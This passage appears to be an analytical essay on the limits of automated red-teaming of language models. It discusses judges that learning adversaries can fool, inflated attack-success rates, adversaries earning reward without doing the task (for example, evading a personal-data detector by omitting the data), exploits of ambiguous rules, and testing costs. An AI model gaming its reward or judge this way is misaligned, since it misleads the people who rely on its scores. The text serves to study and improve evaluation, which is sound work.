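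The model's reply affects the next prompt, but the reply's score never affects which stress comes next. The method is therefore closer to random simulation, although nobody has measured how often real users apply each kind of pressure. It makes models easier to compare because they all face the same procedure, whereas a learning adversary tests each one differently.

Its scoring relies partly on lists of phrases. One component counts words such as "because" and "therefore" as signs of reasoning. Another detects refusals, which raise the robustness score even though the original question was harmless.

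### Judges that an adversary can fool

A judge can be wrong about whether a reply is harmful, whereas a near mid-air collision has an exact definition. An adversary that tries many messages will eventually find the judge's errors. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, and the judge wrongly flags one reply in 1,000. After 10,000 attempts, the tester can expect about ten false reports of harm. An adversary that learns will produce more of them, because it repeats whatever earned a reward.

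*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. This result may not hold for ordinary replies, because people labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many easy refusals. But flagged replies are the ones counted as successful attacks, so reported success rates can be far too high. The paper suggests multiplying these rates by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. If a judge reports a 60% success rate and half of its flags are wrong, the corrected rate is 30%.

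Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, found errors of this kind while training an adversary against a bank's safety filters. They picked out 274 cases that the judge had scored as successes but where its explanation suggested it had flagged the wrong kind of violation. One of the researchers checked them by hand and found that the adversary had not achieved its assigned goal in any of them. Because they chose suspicious cases, the result doesn't show how often the judge is wrong overall.

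An adversary can also earn its reward without doing the task. In one of the bank's tests, it had to write a message containing personal data that a detector would miss. A message without any personal data passes the detector easily, so the reward has to depend on a check that the message contains personal data.

Exact rules solve only part of the problem. Instead of a judge, Jain and colleagues used fixed checks, such as whether a secret code appeared in the output. These checks could miss a secret that the model repeated while refusing to reveal it. Wallace and colleagues report that their adversaries often exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, the rule banned symbols, and the grader failed a reply for using the ordinary characters of another language.

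*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) gives the judge a separate rubric for each goal. This lets one adversary train on many kinds of failure, but each new rubric may have its own loopholes.

### No agreed disturbance model

Engineers can measure how often a sensor is off by a meter, but they have no comparable distribution for what people write. Perplexity is a doubtful substitute. In tests by Hardy and colleagues, the provocations written by people had a higher perplexity than the adversary's messages, so by this measure the human writing was less natural than the machine's. Calculating perplexity with a different model could also change the ranking.

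A company could fit a distribution to its recorded conversations, which would help with accidental failures in ordinary use but much less with deliberate attacks. Unlike wind, a person who plants text on a web page will choose whatever works, however unusual, and can use it thousands of times. The tests of agents therefore restrict what the adversary can access or require its behavior to be plausible, rather than rank failures by likelihood. Their success rates can't be converted into failure probabilities, because importance sampling needs the real likelihood of each message.

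### When runs are cheap

Skipping unpromising runs saves little if each run costs almost nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues write that 24,000 replies can cost $100 or more, or at least 0.4 cents each. A failure predictor for text would probably be a language model too, and running it might cost about as much as generating the reply it would let the tester skip. Failures can also be common. The untrained copy in the ASTPrompter tests got an unsafe reply about once in 38 attempts, so a tester who needed only one example could have found it without any training.

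Runs with agents take longer because each one can involve many messages and tool calls, so a search that learns from few runs is more useful for them. Scoring can also be slow. In the bank's tests, a large judge typically took 3.6 seconds to check whether a message contained the required data, while a specialized model took 0.18 seconds and was slightly more accurate. A tester could screen all replies with the fast model and pass only the suspicious ones to a slower judge or a person. But failures that the fast model missed would never reach the second check, just as a failure predictor's misses would go unnoticed. When Liu and colleagues used the same fast model to look for policy violations, it flagged only 66.5% of those that the large judge had recorded, though some of the recorded violations may have been the large judge's mistakes.
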